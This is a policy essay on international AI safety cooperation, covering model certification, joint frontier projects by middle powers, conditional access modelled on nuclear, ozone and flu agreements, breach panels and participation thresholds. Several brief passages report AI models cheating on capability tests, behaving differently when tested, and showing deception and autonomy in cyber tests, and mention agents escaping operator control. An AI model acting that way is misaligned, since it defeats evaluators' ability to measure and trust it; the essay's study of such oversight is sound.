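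A model can also behave differently because it is being tested. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) reports that in June 2026 one OpenAI model cheated so often that METR couldn't reliably measure the model's capabilities. A certifier should withhold the certificate in such a case, even though the developer will say that nobody has found anything wrong, because the test produced no evidence either way.

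Mythos 5 shows why testing has to continue after release. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model before its launch in June. In July, people discovered that it had behaved alarmingly during cyber tests. The institute said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Members would need a way to suspend a certificate quickly when they learn of such behavior.

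Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* argues that tests give only a coarse picture of a model, and that developers of advanced systems should submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that the probability of harm is low, with evidence for each step. For a hospital assistant, the developer might argue that the model rarely gives dangerous advice, that a filter catches most of what remains, and that a doctor approves every prescription. The certifier can challenge each step separately. Reviewing a safety case takes much more work than reading a test score, and it requires experienced staff.

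Open-weight models are harder to certify because fine-tuning can remove their safeguards. A certificate for the original file is therefore little use to a hospital whose contractor has installed an altered copy. The programme could instead certify the running service, including its filters, its operator and a check that the weights haven't changed. That would protect the hospital's patients but wouldn't stop a criminal from using the same download, so members would have to decide separately whether to certify services built on models that are dangerous without their safeguards.

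### The cost of refusing a stronger model

A country that commits to using only certified models loses out when the best model isn't certified. In the invented values used earlier, frontier access was worth 12 to a country. If the best certified model is worth 10, the country loses 2, and the programme has to make up the difference with something else. If the developer refuses testing and the best certified model is worth only 6, most countries will leave the programme or ignore the rule.

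The loss is smaller when certification only delays adoption. If developers release a new generation every six months and testing takes one month after each launch, members use the previous generation for a sixth of the time. Tax offices could accept that delay, but a team protecting the power grid might not, because criminals won't wait for certification before using the new models. An exception could let such teams use an uncertified model on an isolated system while testing continues.

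Leicht warns against using procurement to protect weak national products, and jokes about French civil servants giving up on a home-grown video tool and telephoning instead. He is writing about industrial policy, but a safety standard could do the same damage if France wrote it so that only Mistral could pass. Publishing the criteria and letting foreign institutes run some of the tests would make that harder.

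### Pooling resources to build a model

Washington can still withdraw a certified American model, so several groups of researchers want middle powers to build their own together. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, AI governance researchers affiliated with Uppsala University, call these countries "bridge powers". Participating countries would pool computing, energy, researchers and data, and share access to the resulting model. For instance, Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity while another country supplied more chips.

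They also argue for partnership on safety grounds. A country that imports a model has no say in its training, whereas a partner could insist that training reward honesty and admitting uncertainty. The partner's own institute could presumably examine the weights without needing a foreign company's permission. They add that such a partnership would not prioritize safety by default.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries should share that cost, and each can then run the model in its own data centres. According to the article, leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and may cost several billion within a few years. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers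 as coming from, or working in, countries other than the US and China. That number is less encouraging than it looks because it includes people who left for California long ago.

Computing power is scarcer. By the article's count, the US had nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in October 2025, China 15 percent and Europe 5 percent. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey put Europe at about a tenth of the American level and expect a large gap to remain through 2030. They think distributed training could help, since it lets data centres in different countries train the same model together. But it doesn't add chips, and nobody has yet demonstrated the newer techniques at the scale of the largest models.

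The European Council on Foreign Relations proposes a more flexible plan called a capability club. The EU would open its planned AI Gigafactories, a €20 billion programme of large computing centres, to countries such as Canada and Britain. These countries would pay a reasonable contribution and open their own computers in return. The club would also fund research into alternatives to today's models, including AI for robots, and help countries in the global south adopt its products. Members would benefit from the shared computers even if they never built a frontier model.

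A related memo, Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, suggests competing on reliability. Industries such as healthcare and banking need to trust a tool before they use it widely. According to the memo, this demand for trustworthy tools is unmet, and countries with strong data protection and courts are well placed to meet it. If that is right, certification would help the partnership sell its models by giving buyers evidence that the models are trustworthy.

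### Leicht's two answers

Anton Leicht has argued both that middle powers can't build frontier AI and that they may have to. In *Import Imperatives*, from early 2026, he argued that they can't because they lack the money, energy, chips and talent, as well as a business that could pay for the next model. He added that even the most ambitious projects outside the US would only match the computing capacity the US had the year before. He advised countries to import frontier AI instead.

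In May, Leicht, in *Threading the Needle*, his newsletter, warned that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective. Then came the American order against Fable 5 in June. Within days, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, set out what a serious attempt to build a frontier model would involve. He proposed a coalition that would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and put the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years. He calls his figures informed guesses:

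| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Existing AI companies, such as Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
| Computing until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
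| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** |

Leicht's figure is more than a hundred times what the OECD.AI article projects a training run will cost even a few years from now. His figure also includes the data centres, the failed experiments, the AI agents that do much of a modern laboratory's programming, and the salaries needed to hire people away from American companies. He considers the price of a final training run misleading because it leaves these out. Countries deciding whether they can afford to stay at the frontier should use something closer to his figure.

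Europe's five planned Gigafactories would have about 100,000 chips each, or half a million in total, which is a sixth of what Leicht thinks the project needs. Construction delays would also be expensive. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over the centre's lifetime. Leicht's project needs 5 to 6 gigawatts, so a year's delay to all of it would cost at least $25–30 billion, though a commercial estimate won't transfer exactly to a state project.

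Between the two essays, he mainly changed his view of the United States. In the first, he saw a complete cut-off as a remote risk that a country could reduce by using several suppliers and keeping a weaker model in reserve. By June he thought no ally could truly rely on American frontier AI. He also became more willing to use the chip supply chain as leverage. He had called that economic suicide, but in *The Moonshot* the coalition threatens to withhold chip-making machines if Washington blocks its purchase of American chips. He admits this would be a highly risky bet.

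His view of the engineering changed less. He still thinks the project has to copy the methods of American laboratories and that cheap shortcuts are unlikely to work. He has moved from saying "can't" to saying "could, with an enormous effort", but he predicts that governments won't make that effort. guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, praises the essay but worries that it amounts to a case for doing nothing. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, question the premise that a country controls AI only if it can produce the whole technology itself, and propose that countries specialise and coordinate.

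Leicht rejects anything less than a frontier model because a weaker one wouldn't protect a country that had lost access to the best. But a safety programme could use a weaker model to study every checkpoint, read all the training data and repeat an experiment years later, which no American company is likely to allow with its own models. A single training run costing a few hundred million dollars might be enough for that. The resulting model wouldn't free Europe from dependence on American AI, and researchers would still have to check their results on the strongest models.

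### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) make a much more radical proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match or outperform people at most intellectual work. They want a single laboratory, run by many countries, to be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member governments would require cloud companies to block training runs above a set size anywhere else. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would only require a licence. That is a hundredth of California's frontier threshold, so applying it now would stop a good deal of ordinary commercial work.

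The laboratory would begin with models no more capable than those that already exist and try to make them demonstrably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable ones. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. It would first use AI for specific scientific problems, such as finding medicines, and share the discoveries among all members. Sharing discoveries is an attractive form of benefit sharing because one more country can use them at almost no cost and without access to a dangerous model.

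Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that putting all the research in one place could slow it down, and they suggest up to ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative. They also acknowledge that safer designs may carry a "safety tax", meaning that they do less for the same effort. Unsafe rivals would then win in an open market, so the plan needs a worldwide ban. They don't address whether a ban is politically feasible, and middle powers couldn't create MAGIC without the US and China, the two countries with the most to give up.

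### Scientist AI

LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on an AI design that might be safer even without a worldwide ban. Its Scientist AI is meant to explain and predict things without pursuing goals or acting on its own. If asked about a disease outbreak, it would estimate how likely each possible cause was, but it wouldn't order vaccines or contact the health minister. LawZero hopes that a system with no goals would have no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off.

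Such a system could also supervise ordinary AI agents. Before an agent ran a command on a hospital network, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the network would block the command if that chance was too high. To estimate this accurately, Scientist AI would need to understand what the agent was doing, which may be difficult if the agent is more capable than it is. Someone could build an agent around Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers, so the design needs controls on how people use it.

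Leicht thinks LawZero's approach is unlikely to reach the frontier. He expects that the companies with the most computing power will probably find any new method first. That matters less for safety, because if an American company copied the method, its models would still become safer. A joint programme could fund this work at a tiny fraction of the cost of *The Moonshot*, and members without a chip industry could contribute researchers.

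### Would another developer add to the race?

Ben Harack, who helped write the Blueprint memo, argues in the University of Oxford's *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project* that a contest between two powers creates pressure towards militarisation and even war. He thinks a shared project would offer a neutral, collaborative third option and improve the chances of avoiding that outcome. The project's members would also have more influence when governments negotiate rules for frontier AI.

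The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* lists fear of dependence among the causes of the pressure to race, along with fear of surprise and of strategic inferiority. A shared model would relieve its members' fear of dependence, but it could increase the other fears in Washington and Beijing, where officials would see a new competitor with public money and leverage over the supply of chip-making machines.

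The danger is greater if the first country to automate AI research gains a lead that keeps growing. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* warns of this outcome and argues that middle powers should restrain development rather than join it. Leicht's project would join it, hiring researchers partly for the methods they bring and using AI agents to speed up its own research. The American companies would have less time to spare for safety if they believed the project might catch up.

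A project's effect on racing therefore depends on what it tries to build. A coalition that has to match the frontier within two years will face most of the same pressures as its American rivals, whatever its founders intend. One that builds a weaker model for research, or a system that supervises other companies' agents, gives nobody much reason to hurry. A frontier project could reduce the danger by committing to the programme's safety standard before training starts and letting outside institutes delay a release, but its members might drop those rules if they fell behind.

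Publishing the weights would also make matters worse. According to Leicht's interview with 80,000 Hours, Washington would worry that terrorists and hostile states could get a freely available model close behind the frontier, and that American companies would have only about four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut them. A coalition that wanted American chips would probably have to keep its best model closed and decide which other countries could use it.

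## Setting conditions and checking that they are kept

A programme that gives countries access to a model must also decide what they have to do to keep it. Making a benefit depend on the recipient keeping stated commitments is called conditionality. For example, a programme might lend a country a restricted model only while the country's institute guards the login keys and reports any breach. Governments have made similar bargains over nuclear technology, ozone-depleting chemicals and flu viruses. Scholars have studied the nuclear bargain most closely, and they disagree about whether it worked.

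### Nuclear help and nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Article IV protects every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that can help others with it commit to doing so. The countries without weapons accept inspections by the IAEA. According to *At What Cost Perfection?*, they demanded disarmament by the five and a share of peaceful technology in return. They were willing to accept unequal treatment over weapons but not "double discrimination", meaning lesser rights to peaceful technology as well.

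Much civilian nuclear assistance comes through bilateral deals. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 such agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving help were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that donors consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance doesn't exist.

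His doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, suggests that this is because cooperation leaves a country with nuclear experts and a nuclear bureaucracy, which make its government more willing to begin a weapons programme. Iran is one of his examples, and in a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations he describes how American civilian aid indirectly helped its weapons effort. Between 1988 and 1992, Iran ran secret plutonium experiments on fuel pellets it had irradiated in its Tehran research reactor.

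The IAEA also helps countries directly, through a technical cooperation programme that provides training, equipment and advice. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) pointed out that earlier research had ignored this programme, although it was the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. They linked IAEA aid on the fuel cycle, meaning the production of reactor fuel and its treatment after use, to a greater likelihood of weapons programmes. If the aid contributed to those programmes, the IAEA has made some bombs a little easier to build while also inspecting countries for signs of them. But governments that already want a bomb have good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle, which may explain some of the link.

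Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. He compared countries that had power reactors with countries that didn't:

| Measure | With a nuclear energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of starting a weapons programme, counting only working reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |
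| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of seeking a bomb in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The 0.51 percent is less alarming than it looks because it represents only about four weapons programmes. Miller adjusted for other differences between the countries, such as wealth, industry and alliances, in nine statistical models. In seven of them, energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of seeking the bomb, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the nine. He concedes that any effect is hard to detect when events are this rare. His results count against a large effect but can't rule out a modest one.

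Reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but Miller argues that they also create political obstacles that roughly cancel out this advantage. A country with a nuclear power programme buys equipment abroad and has large sites that spies and inspectors can watch. It also needs fuel, and when Miller wrote, 31 countries ran such programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American pressure over their nuclear work, most thought Taiwan had to give in, because reactors would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

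This leverage has limits. Miller partly credits it for the nuclear restraint of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Sweden, but all four were friendly to Washington, and he calls them easy cases. India and Pakistan faced American sanctions in the late 1970s, but Washington waived them when it had other priorities, and both countries acquired nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements of every kind, and more than twenty countries in his data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. These countries received mostly knowledge and small equipment. Miller counted large plants that need regular deliveries from abroad. Hymans (2011) goes further than either and argues that civilian cooperation may often hold back a developing country's capacity to build weapons.

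Access to an AI model on the provider's computers resembles imported reactor fuel. The provider can log every query and stop the service, and a cutoff takes effect much sooner than it would with fuel, since a loaded reactor may run for a year or more. Copied weights and technical knowledge are more like the expertise in Fuhrmann's account, because nobody can take them back. Even with hosted access, some of what a country gains is permanent. If it uses a restricted model to find 50 flaws in common software, it still has the list after the provider closes its account.

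### Ozone: money, time and trade limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 aimed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten extra years to meet the targets. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. In 1990 they agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. China and India joined soon afterwards, and eventually every member of the United Nations did.

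The sequence suggests that the fund mattered to China and India, but it doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the trade limits. The protocol's task was also easier than an AI agreement's would be. Factory owners wanted a working refrigerator and didn't care which gas was in it. They lost little by switching to a substitute at a similar price, whereas a government that gives up a frontier model loses the product it wanted.

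A joint AI programme could copy the fund almost unchanged by paying what it costs a country to meet its obligations, such as the price of a secure room. It should be more careful with the grace period. Kenya could reasonably have three years to build a national system for reporting incidents, because a late start harms few people elsewhere. Extra time to meet security rules would be a mistake, because thieves will target the least secure site. A country that isn't ready should use the public interface until it meets the rules for deep access.

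The Montreal Protocol's treatment of violators is also a useful precedent. In 1995 Russia warned that it couldn't meet the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. The other members restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals and asked for regular reports, but didn't expel it. Donors paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000. Russia had admitted the problem itself, which a government is more likely to do if it expects help along with the penalty.

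But the members couldn't rely on every violator to confess. In 2018 scientists who sample the atmosphere found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no production. Measurements from South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. AI has no equivalent of the atmosphere, where anyone can measure the evidence of cheating, so a programme would have to build checks into the access it gives.

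### Flu samples and vaccines

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO), which needed them to track how the virus was changing and to prepare vaccines. Indonesia had one of the world's highest death tolls from the disease. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that poor countries gave away their viruses and then couldn't afford the vaccines that companies made from them.

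Negotiators did not reach a settlement, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, until 2011. Under it, countries share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. A vaccine maker that wants these samples must sign a contract with the WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. It can promise, for example, to donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine, or to reserve at least 10 percent for sale at affordable prices. Companies that use the laboratory network also pay half its running costs.

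The framework's weakness is that it was written for physical samples. A company can now do much of its work from a virus's genetic sequence, which it may be able to download without signing anything.

In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that applies the same idea to other diseases. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as a donation. Governments left the terms for sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex, which they aimed to have ready for their assembly in May 2026. No country can sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, so a dispute over benefits can delay the whole treaty.

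Middle powers have material comparable to the flu samples, such as reports of AI failures in local hospitals and tests in languages that developers rarely check. A developer that wanted this material could sign a standard contract and choose which benefits to provide from a list. It might reserve a small share of its computing capacity for members' cyber defenders during an emergency, or give members' institutes access to its models before release. The contract should cover digital copies from the start, because otherwise a developer could train on a leaked set of test questions and owe nothing for them.

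Unlike a donated vaccine, a donated account on a model like Mythos could help its recipient attack someone. The account therefore needs both limits and supervision, whereas the WHO doesn't need to watch how each vaccine dose is used.

### Naming the duties and the evidence

"Responsible use" is a poor condition, because a provider and a recipient can disagree about it in good faith. Each duty should describe conduct that an outsider can check. An agreement on deep access would need at least four duties:

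| Duty | A clause that someone could check | Evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Only named, vetted staff use the restricted version, from one locked room | Login records, unannounced visits and a staged attempt at theft | An insider who photographs the screen |
| Incident reporting | The institute reports a serious incident within 72 hours of discovering it | Comparison with the developer's records and other members' reports, plus a confidential channel for staff | Incidents that nobody recognised |
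| Permitted uses | Defenders scan only the networks on an agreed list | Query logs checked against the list | What people do with the findings afterwards |
| Sharing results | Other members receive the methods and failure rates within 30 days of a test | Delivery dates and a partial repeat by another institute | Tests that the institute ran and never mentioned |

Query logs are the strongest of these checks and also the most sensitive. If a country's defenders use a foreign model to search its power grid for flaws, the logs amount to a guide for attacking the grid, so the country won't want the provider or the provider's government to browse them. One solution is for the provider's software to flag abuse automatically while the full logs stay encrypted. Two people from different organisations would have to agree before anyone could read them, and a reviewer would then see only the queries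 that bear on a suspected breach.

Concerns like this have weakened earlier agreements. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, recount that the United States rejected a proposed system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing proprietary information. The convention still has no formal inspections, and the world learned from defectors that the Soviet Union had run a secret weapons programme while belonging to it. Even where inspections exist, information from outsiders can be decisive. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA's inspections followed. A programme should therefore protect an employee who reports that a colleague has shared a login, even if the employee's own government would prefer that it went unreported.

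Testing the model can't replace these checks on conduct. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes UK AISI's view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe, partly because nobody can anticipate every way it could cause harm. A ministry required to "use the model safely" might break that condition through a failure that no test could have revealed. But it can fairly be held to keeping the filters on and reporting failures when they happen.

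### Someone other than the provider should judge

A provider that judges breaches has a conflict of interest. It might declare a breach because the institute published an embarrassing report, or because it wants its computing capacity back. It might also overlook a real breach by a large customer. The recipient's government would be no more impartial.

At the IAEA, inspectors establish the facts, and a board of 35 countries decides whether a member has broken its obligations. Thirteen of the board's seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the others rotate. The board can then refer the case to the UN Security Council, which alone can impose sanctions. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, so the penalty depends on great-power politics even though the fact-finding is fairly independent.

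The agency also has two goals, helping countries develop nuclear power and stopping military uses, and Patrick Roberts writes that it isn't clear which takes priority. An AI programme could avoid this problem by putting the staff who grant access and those who investigate breaches in separate offices, with their own budgets and managers. Roberts also finds no consensus on how to handle countries that may be in violation. An AI programme should agree on penalties before any breach occurs.

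Scholefield and colleagues propose giving an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause a developer's work when the risks are unacceptable. These institutes also have the skills to judge whether a recipient has kept its commitments. But most rely on developers to grant access voluntarily, and might hesitate to rule against a company whose next model they hope to test. A five-member panel could reduce this conflict of interest. Frontier states would choose one member, recipient states would choose another, and the two groups would jointly choose the other three for fixed terms. Members would not hear cases involving their own country or a company their institute was negotiating with.

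The panel also needs a rule on who has to prove what. Before a country gets deep access, it should have to show that its facility is secure, because a stolen model can't be recovered. Once it has access, anyone who accuses it of a breach should have to produce evidence. Otherwise a provider could demand that an institute prove it has never misused a login, which no institute could do.

A provider could still suspend access immediately in an emergency, under the kind of clause described earlier. The panel would decide afterwards whether the recipient had done anything wrong. The US government would probably refuse to restore access to a model on the panel's orders. But the programme could make the panel's finding binding for benefits it controls itself, such as salaries from a common fund, so that a country cleared of a breach would at least keep those.

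### From warning to suspension

The first response to a suspected breach should be mild, because many suspicions will be wrong. Suppose a programme carries out 100 reviews a year, and five of them concern countries that have broken a rule. If its checks catch 80 percent of real breaches and wrongly flag 5 percent of compliant countries, it will make four correct accusations and about five false ones. According to Miller's figures, American intelligence overestimated the weapons programmes of countries with nuclear energy in almost half its assessments. Outsiders could see a lot of activity in these countries, and it often looked worse than it was. An AI institute shouldn't similarly come under suspicion because it keeps good logs and so gives reviewers more to see.

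The response could have four steps:

1. **Warning.** The programme describes the suspected breach in private, and the country has ten days to explain or correct it. An account that someone forgot to close would normally end here.
2. **Repair.** The country agrees to a plan with a deadline. If it lacks the money or skills to carry out the plan, the fund pays or another institute sends staff.
3. **Partial suspension.** The country loses the benefit connected with the breach. An institute that has let unvetted staff use a model without safeguards would lose that model but keep its ordinary account.
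4. **Full suspension.** After the panel finds a deliberate or repeated breach, the country loses all members-only benefits until it meets conditions that the decision sets out.

A country that reports its own breach would start one step lower than one that hid it. The programme could skip to partial suspension if the breach put a model's weights at risk.

The later steps have to be severe enough to deter a breach. In the invented units used earlier, suppose that a country loses 1 a year by following a security rule and would lose access worth 4 if suspended for a year. It is better off following the rule if the chance of being caught and suspended for a breach is above one in four. If the penalty is a partial suspension that takes away only 1, the country is better off cheating unless it is certain to be caught. Better detection lets a programme rely on milder penalties, which providers are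 more likely to carry out. Expelling a country that makes essential chip equipment would be a severe penalty, but nobody would expect it to happen.

A suspension also has to end when the country corrects the fault. South Africa faced sanctions over its nuclear programme from the mid-1970s, but other governments were also punishing it for apartheid. Miller writes that South Africa's leaders therefore believed giving up the weapons programme wouldn't get the sanctions lifted. If Washington suspended a country's access over a security breach and then added complaints about its trade with China, the country would have much less reason to fix the breach.

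Providers can also break an agreement. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was still complying. Iran later began to abandon its commitments, as Wasil and colleagues describe. An AI panel should be able to find a provider in breach, for example for failing to supply a promised pre-release version. The recipient could then reduce its own contribution without breaking the agreement.

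### Could sharing spread dangerous capabilities?

Fuhrmann's work is the best evidence for the objection that benefit sharing spreads the dangers a safety programme is supposed to reduce. If training nuclear scientists raised the risk of a bomb, training AI evaluators could also do harm. Evaluators learn to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities and get round its safeguards, and they could use those skills on an open-weight model that nobody is monitoring. Governments that feel threatened would be the most tempted to misuse this training, and South Korea and the Gulf states, which have a lot to offer a programme, are in dangerous regions.

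The risk is real but varies greatly between benefits. A course on checking translated prompts teaches almost nothing about attacking anyone, but one on getting a model to design a pathogen is dangerous, and a programme could restrict it to a few vetted people at one site. Expertise alone also won't produce a frontier model, because building one takes a very large number of chips. That protection will weaken if the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a programme should review its courses as often as it reviews its models.

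Refusing to share also has risks. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. But in a 1983 report, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme and judged that Iraq's chances of a weapon by the 1990s depended critically on getting a reactor from abroad. By the Gulf War of 1990–91, according to Miller, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude bomb. Similarly, a country that can't get a hosted American model may run a downloaded one on computers whose logs outsiders won't see, whereas hosted access gives the provider some chance of noticing misuse.

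That argument doesn't justify sharing everything. If the hosted model is much more capable than the downloaded one, a few weeks of misuse before anyone notices could do more harm than years of misuse of the weaker model. The case for sharing is strongest when a benefit adds little danger to what the country could do anyway, or when the provider can detect misuse quickly. Providers can't detect misuse of weights that have left a secure site, so any weights they offer would need to add little danger. In practice, that means models whose close equivalents are already public.

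### When a condition becomes coercion

The opposite objection is that conditions give frontier states a way to control other countries. Most people outside Taiwan were probably glad that it gave up its nuclear weapons program under pressure in 1977. But the threat to cut off its nuclear fuel worked because Taiwan needed the fuel, and the same threat could have worked just as well to make Taiwan buy American aircraft. A country that runs its hospitals on a foreign model would be open to the same pressure.

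Some pressure is unavoidable, because conditions have no effect unless someone is willing to enforce them. The useful distinction is between conditions that reduce a danger created by the benefit, such as logging the use of a model without safeguards, and conditions that use the benefit to obtain something else, such as requiring the recipient to vote with Washington at the United Nations or buy all its computing from one American company. The agreement should list every condition when the country joins, and adding a new one should require the consent of the members it affects. Otherwise a provider could wait until a country had become dependent and then demand more.

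A demand that the recipient stop building its own advanced models is harder to justify. France might get access to the best American models on the condition that Mistral stays below a certain size. This has a plausible safety purpose, because each additional frontier developer may add to the race. But if American companies accept no limit, France would be agreeing to the double discrimination that governments refused in the 1960s. The demand would be much easier to defend if every member's developers had to meet the same standard, including inspections above the same threshold. The uranium fuel bank avoided a similar dispute by letting its customers keep their right to enrich.

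The parties will remain unequal even if the same rules apply to all of them. The United States could do without Ghana's incident reports far more easily than Ghana's hospitals could do without a model they had come to rely on. Written conditions and an independent panel make it harder to disguise a commercial demand as a safety rule, but they don't remove that imbalance. A government that finds the remaining pressure unacceptable should be able to leave the agreement on reasonable notice, with time to move its services to another model.

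### What should stay unconditional

Some benefits shouldn't depend on whether a country meets the conditions, because withholding them would endanger people everywhere. The clearest examples are warnings about serious incidents and fixes for security flaws.

Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in software that runs hospital networks in 40 countries. The maker writes a fix, and the programme gives it only to its ten members so that other countries have a reason to join. Criminals obtain a copy, compare the repaired software with the old version and work out where the flaw was. Hospitals in the other 30 countries are now in more danger than before anyone found the flaw. Attackers can also use the computers they take over there to reach hospitals in member countries, so withholding the fix makes members less safe too.

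A threat to withhold a fix wouldn't be very believable, for the same reason that it makes no sense to stop testing models to punish a free-rider. A programme therefore gives up little bargaining power by publishing the fix. It can instead threaten to withdraw benefits whose loss would mainly harm the country being punished, such as computing time, research posts and access to a restricted model.

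Indonesia's refusal to share flu samples that everyone needed is the hardest case for this view, because it drew attention to an unfair system and helped bring about a better one. But in the meantime, laboratories had less information about a deadly virus, and Indonesians were among the people most exposed to it. A joint AI programme should settle the division of benefits in advance, so that no member has to withhold safety information to be heard. The duty to report a serious danger should then bind every member at all times, including a frontier state in the middle of a dispute and a recipient whose access is suspended.

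The programme could share security warnings unconditionally and still withhold some details. A country needs to know which software to update and how to recognise an attack, but it doesn't need a working copy of the attack. The programme could withhold that even from its own members until most of them had installed the fix. If a government might exploit a warning before others could respond, the programme could tell the software's maker first and publish the warning and the fix together. It could also reserve confidential analysis, such as evidence about who carried out an attack, for countries that report their own incidents.

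The same reasoning covers instructions for shutting down an AI agent that has escaped its operator's control, an emergency contact who answers at any hour, and repairs to the model. If Kenya's testers find that a model gives dangerous instructions in Kiswahili, the developer should correct the fault for Kiswahili speakers in Tanzania, even if Tanzania hasn't joined. The reasoning applies less clearly to ordinary services. A suspended country has no permanent claim to a subsidised model for its hospitals, but its patients didn't break the rules, so the hospitals should have enough time to switch to another model safely.

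## Getting many countries to join together

A programme with fair conditions and an impartial panel still needs members, and governments have good reasons to let others sign first. Suppose Canada, Japan and Kenya each think joint safety research would be worth the cost if enough others took part. To join, Canada would have to hire evaluators and get a budget through parliament. If Japan then stayed out, Canada would have paid for its share of a programme that never started. Japan faces the same risk, so the two countries each wait for the other to join first.

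Under a minimum-participation clause, an agreement takes effect only once a stated number or set of countries has joined. This can keep countries from waiting for each other to sign. Canada, for example, can sign first because its duties begin only when the others' do. The main difficulty is choosing how many countries to require.

### Where to set the threshold

In the ten-country illustration, each member bears a cost of 5, and its work gives a benefit of 1 to every country, member or not. Suppose the agreement takes effect once six countries join. The table shows each country's net payoff, first without any reward and then with model access for members. Members value that access at 4.8, the figure calculated earlier for a promise that the provider has a 0.6 chance of keeping.

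| Members | Each member, no access | Each member, with access | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 5.8 | 6 |
| 7 | 2 | 6.8 | 7 |
| 8 | 3 | 7.8 | 8 |
| 9 | 4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.8 | none left |

Without model access, membership stops at six countries, as before. With access, joining would raise a seventh country's payoff from 6 to 6.8, so it joins. The eighth, ninth and tenth countries each gain the same 0.8 by joining. If access were worth only 3, joining would lower the seventh country's payoff from 6 to 5, and the programme would stay at six members.

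Access worth 4.8 would in principle also persuade the first six countries to join, one at a time. But a developer is unlikely to set up secure access for a group of only two countries, so the earliest members couldn't count on getting it. The clause protects them until the group is large enough to bargain.

A threshold of ten prevents free-riding only if countries expect the others to stick to it. If they do, a country that refused would get nothing and a country that joined would get 5, even without model access, but a single refusal would block the whole agreement. After a refusal, the other nine could still get 4 each by going ahead, so they would be tempted to lower the threshold. A country that expects them to do so can refuse and collect 9.

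A country may fail to ratify for reasons unrelated to the programme, such as its government falling or its parliament running out of time. If each of ten countries has a 90 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all ten will ratify is about 35 percent, while the chance that at least six will is over 99 percent. An indispensable country can also demand concessions, such as looser security rules for itself.

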